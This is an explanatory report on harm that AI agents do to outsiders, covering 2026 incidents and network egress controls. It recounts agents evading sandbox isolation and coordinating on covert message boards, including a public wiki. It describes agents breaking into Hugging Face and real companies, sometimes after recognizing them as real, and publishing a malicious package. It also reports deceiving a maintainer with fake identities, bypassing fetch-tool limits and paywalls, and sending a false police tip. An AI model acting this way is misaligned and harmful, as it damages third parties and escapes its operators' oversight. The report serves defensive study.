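# Outbound harm controls for organizations running autonomous agents

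## What outbound harm is and who can prevent it

Outbound harm is harm that an organization's AI agents do to people or systems outside it. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Organizations run agents to write software, compare prices, answer customers and test computer security, and much of that work needs an internet connection. An agent can use the same connection to harm people who have no dealings with the organization, for example by breaking into their systems, flooding their websites with traffic, pestering them with messages or filing a false report.

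The operator is the organization that runs the agents and decides what they can reach. The model provider is the company that supplies the model. An AI laboratory testing its own agents is both provider and operator. A third party is a person or organization that the agents affect but that never agreed to deal with them.

Network security usually aims to keep attackers out and the organization's data in, and official requirements follow that aim. FedRAMP, the program through which the US government approves cloud services for federal agencies, sorts security controls into three baselines called Classes B, C and D. In FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection (SC)*, all three include protecting one's own system from denial-of-service attacks (events that make a service unavailable, often by flooding it with traffic), and Class D includes preventing data leaks. None includes restricting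 individuals' ability to launch denial-of-service attacks on others, or detecting and denying outgoing traffic that threatens other people's systems. Looking for such traffic is called extrusion detection, which myctrl.tools' *SC-7(9) Restrict Threatening Outgoing Communications Traffic* describes as a search for internal threats to external systems. Classes C and D already call for much of the necessary machinery, including refusing connections by default and sending chosen traffic through proxy servers, but the baselines don't require organizations to use it to protect outsiders.

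Writing about agent security also tends to focus on harm to the organization running the agent. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists as assets sensitive data, credentials, the underlying infrastructure and the integrity of the agent's behavior. Of the survey's seven attacker goals, only fraud plainly reaches people outside the organization, through phishing and scam messages. Agent security and outbound harm do overlap, since an attacker who hijacks an agent may use it against someone else.

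### The path of a tool call

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent. It sends millions of queries an hour to another company's API, the interface through which programs request data, and slows the service for everyone else. Several parties handle each query on its way out.

The agent's software sends the model the task and the results so far, and the model returns text that names a tool and fills in the details, such as which address to fetch. This request is a tool call, and at this stage it is only text. The model provider can block it, or can later warn, slow down or suspend the account. The provider's logs record what went into the model, what came out, when, and for which account, but the provider can't see the agent's tools or its actions in the world. Providers also switch off protections for some purposes.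 In the incidents that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reviews, the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure what they could do. If an operator runs a downloaded model on its own machines, there is no outside provider to block the call.

Next the text reaches the agent software, which the operator controls. Dehghantanha describes this software as a loop that plans, selects a tool, executes the call and updates the state. The operator's best chance to step in is after the software selects a tool and before the call runs. At that point, a monitor (a rule, a classifier or a second model that checks the agent's actions) can raise an alarm or block the call, and a rate limit can cap how fast the agent makes calls. Dehghantanha advises treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" and validating its output before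 anything runs. But one tool call may start a script that sends ten thousand requests. The provider then sees only one call, and a monitor that counts calls without reading the script records only one.

The ten thousand requests do show up at the edge of the operator's network, where the operator can use egress filtering to block or allow connections as they leave. The strictest form is an allowlist, which permits connections only to listed destinations. The operator can also force all requests through a forward proxy, a server that checks and logs them on the way out.

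Companies beyond that edge know much less about what an agent is doing. A cloud host that rents machines to the operator can see how much traffic each one sends and to which addresses, and can disconnect a machine, but it doesn't know what task the agent is on. The internet providers that carry the traffic know even less, and encryption hides most of the content from both. Either can act on a flood of traffic but has little information for judging a single odd request.

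The recipient finally sees the request in full. It can refuse the request, slow it down, demand a login or block the source, and it pays for each of these defenses itself. But it can't readily tell whose agent sent the request. Chocron and colleagues point out that agents are no more anonymous than people, since they use the same accounts and networks. However, the recipient has the evidence of the traffic and the provider has the evidence of the account, so neither can match the two alone. A recipient that traces the traffic to a network can write to the network's abuse contact, a published address for such reports, but the report may go unread.

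Only the operator can have both the agent's transcript and a log of what left the network. The transcript is the full record of the agent's instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results. The operator is therefore the natural place for most controls, and if it is careless, everyone further along has only poor substitutes for these records.

### Four kinds of outbound harm

What the third party suffers decides which controls have a chance of noticing, so it makes sense to sort outbound harm by its effect.

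- Intrusion is entry into a system that the agent has no right to enter, for instance by exploiting a software flaw or using someone else's password. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models did this to real organizations during security tests.
- Overload is more traffic than a service can comfortably bear. The price-monitoring agent is a case of it, and every one of its queries might be proper if it came alone.
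- Unwanted or false messages include spam, harassment, invented reports and forms that the agent had no business sending. Chocron and colleagues imagine an agent with orders to reduce cancellations, which discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates until it is harassing customers.
- Misuse of access is the use of a legitimate opening, such as an account, a key or a public page, for something its owner does not allow. One category in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) fits here: Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that sat behind a token or a fee.

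The border between intrusion and misuse of access is blurry, but a workable test is whether the agent had any permission to be in the system. An agent that is allowed to read a public site but takes its paid content has misused its access, whereas one that runs its own commands on the site's server has intruded.

Counting requests is enough to detect overload. A connection's destination or a request's unusual form often reveals intrusion. A false message may be recognizable only to someone who reads it and knows the facts, and only someone who knows what the owner permitted can recognize misuse of access.

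Chocron and colleagues trace unintentional harm to three sources. The agent may pursue its goal too hard or misread it. The operator may have set the agent up badly, say with a program that retries forever. Or something in the agent's surroundings may redirect it, as when the agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page. Any of the three can cause floods, break-ins or bad messages. Chocron and colleagues treat malicious operators separately, which makes sense because an operator that wants the harm will not switch on controls against it, so preventing it is left to providers, hosts and recipients.

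### Why operators buy too little protection

Suppose a control costs an operator $100,000 a year and prevents $30,000 in losses to the operator and $200,000 in losses to strangers. The control saves $130,000 overall but leaves the operator $70,000 worse off, so an operator that considers only its own finances will not adopt it.

Economists call the strangers' $200,000 an externality, an effect on others that no payment reflects. According to *Economics of Malware*, a working paper for the OECD (van Eeten and Bauer, 2008), a profit-seeking firm keeps spending on security until the next euro would bring it less than a euro of benefit. The firm leaves out costs and benefits to third parties unless they also affect the firm, for example through its reputation. Even a rational, well-informed firm may therefore spend less on security than would be best for everyone.

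With agents the sum can grow quickly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expresses expected harm as a product of four terms:

expected harm = probability of failure × exposure × action authority × propagation

The externality is the sum of this product over every party the agent's action reaches. Propagation is the term that distinguishes an agent's mistake from a clerk's. The book's example is an agent that places forty orders before anyone looks. Because the terms multiply, an operator can reduce the harm without making the model more reliable. Halving what the agent can do before someone checks halves the product if the other terms stay the same. A rate limit reduces propagation, and an allowlist mainly restricts authority.

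Liability after the fact, or regulation beforehand, can shift the cost of the harm back to the operator. Both depend on someone being able to trace the harm to an actor. Victims, who are often not the people who gave the agent permission, also need a way to object. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests that they seldom have one. Effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30 of the artifacts in that study's corpus, but they rarely led to a notice, an identifier for the action or a way to challenge it.

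Operators may still pay for some controls out of self-interest. For example, a proxy that stops secrets from leaking also stops some attacks on outsiders. The shortfall should be worst for controls where outsiders get nearly all the benefit, such as a cap on how much traffic agents may send to other people's websites, or a staffed desk for complaints.

### What internet providers faced with botnets and spam

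Internet providers ran into the same problem in the 2000s. Criminals were infecting home computers with bots, which are remotely controlled programs, and joining them into botnets that sent spam and knocked websites offline. The owners often noticed nothing, because malware writers kept the effect on the infected machine small. The provider could disconnect the machine, but most of the benefit would go to the strangers under attack. A UK House of Lords committee concluded in 2007 that providers had no incentive to disconnect infected customers and had a reason not to, since those customers would call the help line. A medium-sized provider told van Eeten and Bauer that an incoming call cost it €8 on average and an outgoing one €16.

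Networks that sent spam were in much the same position. Sending it cost them little, while the recipients paid for filters and storage and lost time dealing with it.

Still, van Eeten and Bauer thought the committee had overstated its case. They and their team interviewed 57 professionals in 2007, and every internet provider among them described substantial efforts against infected machines, though no law required it. Most dated the shift toward such efforts to around 2003. Providers had begun to bear some of the harm themselves, partly because other networks were using blocklists, which are published lists of addresses whose traffic they refuse. At one provider, spammers opened more than a thousand email accounts, the provider's mail servers landed on a blocklist, and 30,000 customers called about mail that no longer arrived. The company then spent millions on equipment to monitor its network.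 Providers also depended on favors from security staff at other networks, who expected them to act on complaints in return.

That evidence comes from the providers' own staff, in a handful of richer countries, and firms that agree to such interviews are probably not the worst offenders. Even these interviews suggest that the pressure could be weak. One security expert said that a listing of a single customer's address had "exactly zero impact" on the provider. Another provider checked its own network and found that outside complaints covered only a small percentage of the compromised machines it could see. Van Eeten and Bauer concluded that the incentives usually pointed in the right direction but were often too weak.

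Operators run agents deliberately, whereas Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan (2012), in *Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks*, assume that malicious bots arrive without the user's permission or conscious understanding. An internet provider therefore had to find the infection, convince a customer who knew nothing about it, and hope for a successful repair, which might mean wiping the disk and could fail even then. An agent's operator has no customer to convince. It started the agent, knows or can find out which machine the agent is on, and can stop the agent and read the transcript. The operator is also an identifiable organization, though outsiders may need time to identify it. Chocron and colleagues note that when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, the connection emerged only once the two companies' separate investigations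 converged.

The other difference, which makes the problem harder, is that an agent can do harm with a single well-formed request. Bots were already difficult to distinguish from normal traffic by 2012, according to Livingood and colleagues, because they had begun using encryption and ordinary web protocols, but a machine that sends spam or joins a flooding attack can usually be detected by its traffic volume. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports a case in which a Claude model carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. A single message to a page that invites messages from the public would pass any test of volume, and probably any test of destination. The problem was that the tip was untrue, and the evidence for that was in the agent's transcript.

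## What agents did to outsiders in 2026 and who noticed

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each disclosed that their agents had acted against outsiders during tests. All three had transcripts of the agents' actions, but the victim of the largest attack noticed it before the operator did, and several smaller intrusions went unnoticed for months.

### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

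In early July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. An agent completes one by breaking into a program and retrieving a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test and relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but the agents got around both restrictions.

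On July 8 the agents began sharing a message board. About 1,200 agents used it and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluation group. Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent drove most of the attack.

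The agents guessed that Hugging Face might host material related to the test. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents wanted the solutions. METR instead thought that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, because they had already worked out how to produce the flags but believed that the scoring program would reject any flag they had cheated to get. OpenAI's version of the program did not check for cheating, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

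*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions the agents took between July 9 and July 13. Most of them failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The agents still ran commands on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets, copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for several internal services. They went from a first foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

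The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to the tests. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. OpenAI reported in July that its agents had also entered four accounts on four other services. The agents also took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack.

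Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the attacker was an autonomous agent system but that the company could not tell whose. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

On July 19 a security alert drew OpenAI's attention to odd activity on its own research systems, where agents were still breaking into machines. Staff who investigated on July 20 found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made contact nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines and a week after the attack ended.

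OpenAI wrote in its first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the July 19 alert, but according to the later technical report, nothing at that point connected the alert to Hugging Face. OpenAI might eventually have made the connection from the credentials alone, but Hugging Face's public disclosure and its investigators' notes made it quicker.

There had been earlier warnings. On May 26, in an unrelated training run, agents used six Hugging Face users' exposed credentials to create a repository there. Around the same time, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On July 4, the agents' heavy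 activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed cyber tests on July 7. The leaders who handled that outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

The restriction on internet access was therefore the first control to fail. OpenAI also had a working alarm two weeks before the attack but lacked an effective rule for when an alarm should end a run, a problem that more sensitive detection would not have fixed.

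METR's numbers for the attack are estimates. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at July 7 to 13. They had over a thousand very long transcripts to review and delegated much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". The dates of the compromise are more reliable because Hugging Face and OpenAI reconstructed them from different logs.

### Anthropic found its cases in old transcripts

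OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that staff began the search on July 23 with 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. They stopped all cyber tests that day and had identified three intrusions by the next day. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, they found a set that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth intrusion from January.

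The four cases had the same cause. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the exercises, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a flag. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

In the case Anthropic considered most serious in its July assessment, a fictional target company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional target and attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's September assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The model recognized in all four runs that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

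Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, expecting a fictional company's machines to download it. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs and scans new packages. The model obtained that company's credentials through the package and used them to enter its database.

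An internal research model, also unable to reach its target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the system as real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript, it kept attacking in most reruns, and Anthropic now thinks the stop may have been luck. The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has published much less about this case than about the others.

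Anthropic reached two of the three organizations from the July report before publishing, and neither had detected anything. PyPI's automatic defenses did remove the malicious package. Removing a package protects future users, but it doesn't alert the operator of the agent that wrote it that something has gone wrong.

The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so someone watching live would have had hours to step in. Anthropic instead learned of the January intrusion about seven months later. Its July report names two missing controls that could have helped: checking every route to the internet before the test, and monitoring the logs in real time. The first looks stronger, since Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

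Anthropic also suggested in July that clearer instructions might have prevented the intrusions. Its later experiments only partly support that idea. When researchers edited the Opus 4.7 transcript to include hints that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 was harder to deter and kept taking offensive actions even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

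Those experiments led Anthropic to revise its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, reasoning that the models believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that the company had relied too heavily on what they said they believed. An operator that reads only a model's stated reasoning could make the same mistake.

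After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known cases again and nothing else as severe. Few operators could run a search that large, and this one depended on Claude recognizing harm done by other Claude models.

Meta and Google had similar accidents. Both have confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

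### The AI Security Institute caught its agents after three days

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models in late July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

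Those rates are not independent, because later agents found and used accounts left by an earlier one. That agent had posted public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts.

In the worst episode, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code.

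A maintainer recognized the code as malicious and refused it. A member of the public who distrusted it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, which seems to mean that no attack succeeded. The people involved still had to deal with a crowd of fake supporters and work out what the code did. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented worse outcomes.

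The activity ran from July 25 to July 28. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team began reading the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious proposal, and ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. This was by far the fastest response in any of these cases. It was quick because the people who received the alert could read the transcripts and had the authority to stop the test.

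AISI had given its agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the model providers' filters against hacking. It used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, but for this one it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and had not revisited the decision as models improved. It also had no monitor designed to watch the exercise as it ran. The agents had no explicit instruction to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. AISI points out that the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

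### Outside researchers found the agents on DseWiki

OpenAI's agents also used other people's websites to talk to one another. In the spring, agents taking a timed test began trading answers on DseWiki, which Fortune (2026) describes as a largely dormant German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit.

According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, the agents started posting lists of links on May 24, and on June 2 a human moderator noticed them and cleaned up what looked like spam. From June 16 the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, or more than one a minute. The moderator kept deleting pages, and the agents responded by making backup copies. Activity fell to zero on June 22, which Willison presumes was because OpenAI shut the agents down. There was one more burst on July 1 and 2.

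The full count is uncertain. Reuters, which had the researchers' report first, reported more than 15,000 edits. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* gives 3,700 distinct names over six weeks. The agents chose their own names, and one agent could have used several, so the number of names isn't a count of agents. Some of the posts discussed ways to attack the wiki and impersonate its moderators.

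The moderator saw the harm within nine days but had only the edits as evidence. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the same edits in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorized agents. With two colleagues, they worked out what the agents had been doing. Reuters published their findings in early September, more than three months after the first posts.

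Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board* reports that sources told Reuters OpenAI had known about the activity for weeks and had not made it public. A spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and so would not have belonged in the report on it, and that OpenAI had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents. That explains why the report left out the wiki, but not why OpenAI published nothing about it elsewhere.

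Volunteers soon found more sites where the agents had gathered, as Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes, and Fortune (2026) reported 12 additional websites. Between May and July, agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built. They also requested a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, which left one person's access key in a log that anyone could read.

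DseWiki accepted edits from everyone, so the agents could misuse it without breaking in. Each edit by itself would have looked like a minor nuisance. OpenAI had intended its restrictions to stop these agents from posting anything online. When those restrictions failed, the moderator of this volunteer-scale website had to delete pages by hand while the agents restored them.

### Agents also caused trouble during ordinary work

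Most of the intrusions above began with an instruction to hack something. In its report of October 9, Anthropic described a milder set of cases, from its evaluations and its own staff's use of Claude, and sorted them into four categories:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
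- Claude got around limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Under the classification in the previous section, the first category is intrusion, the second is unwanted or false messages (such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police), and the third is misuse of access. In the last category, the agent evades its own operator's control, which may not harm outsiders directly but removes a protection they depend on.

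The tasks included web searches, scientific analysis, filling in forms and collecting data, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. In most of the cases, Claude couldn't finish the task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. The OpenAI agents given unsolvable tasks did much the same, with far worse results.

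Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that the behavior was much less severe than in the cyber tests. Outsiders can't easily check that judgment because Anthropic withheld the organizations' names and gave fewer details, partly at the organizations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

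Anthropic then suspended live web access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures are in place, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). This is a drastic response to incidents with minimal impact, and it suggests that Anthropic did not yet trust its narrower controls to separate harmless browsing from harmful browsing.

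According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures if the test questions had specified the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. It also concedes that people give agents vague tasks every day. An operator with thousands of users can't rewrite all their requests the way a laboratory can rewrite its test questions.

Cases from outside the laboratories are harder to find. In early 2026 an agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The attack harmed his reputation and, like the false police tip, required no break-in or unusual volume of traffic.

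### The incidents compared

The table gives the time until the operator knew, where there is enough published information to work it out. "Missing control" means a control that was absent or failed.

| Incident | Effect on outsiders | Who noticed first | Time until the operator knew | Missing control | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Commands run on 41 machines; private code and credentials taken; accounts on other services used | Hugging Face | 9 days from the first commands on its machines | Effective network isolation; a rule for stopping runs after an alert | OpenAI |
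| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 or later | One company's credentials and user data taken, records deleted | Anthropic, in a review of transcripts | Up to about 3 months | Check of internet access before the test; live monitoring; stated limits on targets | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5, April 2026 or later | Malicious package run on 15 systems; a security company's database entered | PyPI's automatic defenses removed the package; Anthropic found the cause | Up to about 3 months | Same as for Opus 4.7 | Anthropic |
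| Anthropic research model, April 2026 or later | About 9,000 targets scanned, one application entered | Anthropic, in a review of transcripts | Up to about 3 months | Same as for Opus 4.7 | Anthropic |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Third parties' systems entered | Anthropic, in a later review | About 7 months | Check of internet access; stated limits on targets | Anthropic |
| AISI's hacking exercise, July 25–28, 2026 | 19 unsanctioned actions, including attempts to deceive a maintainer | AISI's security monitoring; a maintainer separately spotted the malicious code | Up to 3 days | Restricted internet access; a monitor built for the exercise | AISI |
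| OpenAI agents on DseWiki, May–July 2026 | Over 15,000 edits to a small public wiki | The wiki's moderator; researchers later traced the activity | Unknown; public after more than 3 months | Effective restriction on posting | Reuters, Willison |
| Claude in ordinary tasks, reported October 2026 | Commands run on a server, forms sent, restricted data reached | Not published | Not published | Clear task limits; sufficient monitoring | Anthropic |

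### Limits of this evidence

Nearly all of these agents belonged to organizations that were testing them, and in the worst cases the testers had switched off safeguards and asked for hacking. The incidents show that capable agents can do this kind of harm when containment fails, but they provide little evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same with its normal safeguards on. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, and Anthropic expects the behavior in its four intrusions to be unlikely in ordinary use.

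Neither published rate can be multiplied by the number of agents in the world to estimate total harm. Anthropic's first search found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12, a rate almost 2,000 times higher. But Anthropic counted only break-ins, across a wide variety of runs in which the model might have reached the internet, while AISI counted every unsanctioned action in a single hard exercise with the internet open.

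Some of these incidents are also related, so the number of independent cases is smaller than it looks. All four of Anthropic's intrusions came from one partner's exercises, and Mythos 5 accounts for the malicious package and most of AISI's 19 actions. OpenAI's message boards let one agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others. A control that would have prevented several of these incidents may therefore address only one mistake.

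The list contains only incidents that someone detected and then made public. Anthropic's first search missed a case in its own records. Researchers found DseWiki because they went looking, and volunteers found more sites within days. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehavior across the major AI companies by July, though that count may include incidents that didn't harm outsiders.

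Some kinds of harm are probably easier to detect than others. A break-in at a technology company leaves logs, and the company has staff who read them. A false form or an unwanted message may end up in a spam folder, and no one would have reason to suspect an agent. The list therefore likely underrepresents the small, ordinary harms that a business's agents might cause, which are the ones most operators would need controls for. The laboratories could go back through millions of transcripts once they knew what to look for, but an operator that deletes its transcripts after a week could not have found a case like the one from January.

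## Restricting where agents can connect

OpenAI and Anthropic both meant to keep the agents that caused their worst incidents off the internet, while AISI deliberately left its agents' access open. In each case, a working restriction on connections would have prevented most of the harm, regardless of the models' tendencies. Such a restriction works only on traffic that passes through it, and what it can block depends on how much information it can read about each connection.

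### What a filter can check

When an agent fetches a page from docs.python.org, Python's documentation site, its machine first looks up the site's IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, through a domain name server. It then connects to that address, sets up encryption with the server, and sends the request for the page. An operator can put a filter at any of these steps, and later filters have more information to work with.

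A firewall checks the IP address and port of each connection. The port is a number that tells the receiving machine which service the traffic is for, usually 443 for encrypted web pages. A firewall works whether or not the agent's software is set up to use it, so it is the best tool for blocking everything outside a short list. But thousands of websites may share one address because they use the same content delivery network, a company that serves copies of other companies' pages. A rule that allows one of these sites allows all of them. Addresses also change, so the list goes out of date.

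A filter on domain lookups restricts names instead. The operator runs the name server that the agent's machine uses, and the server answers only for permitted names. Most programs can't connect without an answer. However, the name server doesn't handle the connection itself, so it can't stop a program that already has an address. A permitted name can also lead to an unexpected address. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a check in Codex, the company's coding agent, that blocks a permitted name if it leads to a private address, such as one inside the operator's own network. OpenAI says the check reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and advises operators who expect hostile name servers to enforce the restriction at a lower layer too.

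When the agent's machine opens an encrypted connection, it normally sends the server's name unencrypted. A filter on the network path can check that name against the allowlist and drop the connection if it isn't listed, without decrypting anything. The built-in proxy in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also filters by requested hostname without decrypting traffic. The content that follows stays encrypted, so this kind of filter can't distinguish reading a page from posting on it. It also can't verify that the name matches the real destination. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, warns that traffic for another site can sometimes pass under a permitted name.

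A forward proxy that decrypts traffic has the most information. It accepts the agent's encrypted connection itself, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. For this to work, the agent's machine must trust a certificate that the operator issues. The proxy can then check the path, which is the part of the web address after the site's name, and the method, which is the kind of request. GET asks for a page, HEAD asks only for information about it, POST submits something, and DELETE asks the site to remove something. Rules about methods need decryption. For example, *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex's read-only mode turns off a whole type of connection because the proxy can't look inside to see whether the agent is only reading.

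Decryption causes some programs to stop working because they reject the operator's certificate. It also gives the proxy access to every password and key that the agent sends, so anyone who breaks into the proxy gets them all.

The levels work best together. A July 2026 post from the CNCF (the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports open-source infrastructure software) describes a small test setup for an agent called OpenClaw. All of the agent's requests had to go through a forward proxy, and firewall rules dropped any other outgoing traffic. The proxy logged each request and, in one configuration, blocked every site but two. But according to the post, these limits don't make an agent's decisions correct or safe.

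### An example policy

Take an agent that maintains a Python program. It reads documentation, installs packages from PyPI and files tickets about bugs in a supplier's software. The supplier keeps its tickets on a service that many other companies also use. The operator could write this policy:

- On docs.python.org, allow GET and HEAD.
- On pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org, where the packages are, allow GET and HEAD.
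- On tickets.example.com, allow GET and POST, but only for paths under /projects/supplier/issues/.
- Refuse and log everything else.

The table shows five requests tested against the policy. Each column gives the result if the operator had only that filter and enforced every part of the policy that the filter can check.

| Request | IP address and port | Domain lookup | Server name | Decrypting proxy |
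|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download a package from PyPI | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Submit a form on an unlisted site that shares an IP address with docs.python.org | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Register an account on pypi.org in order to publish a package | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| Post a ticket in another company's project on tickets.example.com | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
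| File a false bug report with the supplier | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |

Four of these requests are unwanted. The firewall stops none of them, the two name filters stop one, and the proxy stops three. The false bug report gets through every control because the policy permits the request and only its content is wrong.

Products match domain rules differently, which can change what an agent is able to reach. PyPI receives uploaded packages at upload.pypi.org. In the firewall GitHub provides for its Copilot coding agent, a rule allowing a domain also covers its subdomains, so a rule for pypi.org would let the agent reach the upload server. In Codex's local network settings, a rule for an exact host matches only that host, so the same rule would not let the agent reach that server.

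Some products can't enforce the whole policy either. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes two settings for the cloud version of Codex, a list of permitted domains and an option to block all methods except GET, HEAD and OPTIONS (a request for a list of what the server accepts). The documented settings apply to the agent's whole environment, so an operator can't use them to let the agent file tickets by POST while stopping it from submitting forms on PyPI. GitHub's firewall accepts rules for individual paths. An operator that needs rules for both methods and paths may have to run its own proxy or handle ticket filing through a separate tool instead of network rules.

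### Harm through permitted sites

Vendors mostly present these filters as protection for the operator. GitHub says that limiting internet access helps manage the risk of leaking code or other sensitive information. The risks OpenAI lists are hidden instructions in web pages, stolen code or secrets, malware, and content with license restrictions. An operator who writes an allowlist with those risks in mind will list sites that are unlikely to harm the operator, but the agent may still be able to harm those sites or their users.

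PyPI is a reasonable site to include on an allowlist, but it is where Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package. A plain allowlist might still have stopped the model by accident. The model needed an email address to register on PyPI, and Anthropic recounts that the model tried several ways of getting a phone number to open an email account before it found a free provider that didn't require one. An allowlist meant for installing packages would not have included that provider's site. But an agent that already had a PyPI account, or could find someone else's credentials, would not have needed an email address. A rule against submitting anything to PyPI is therefore safer than relying on obstacles at other sites.

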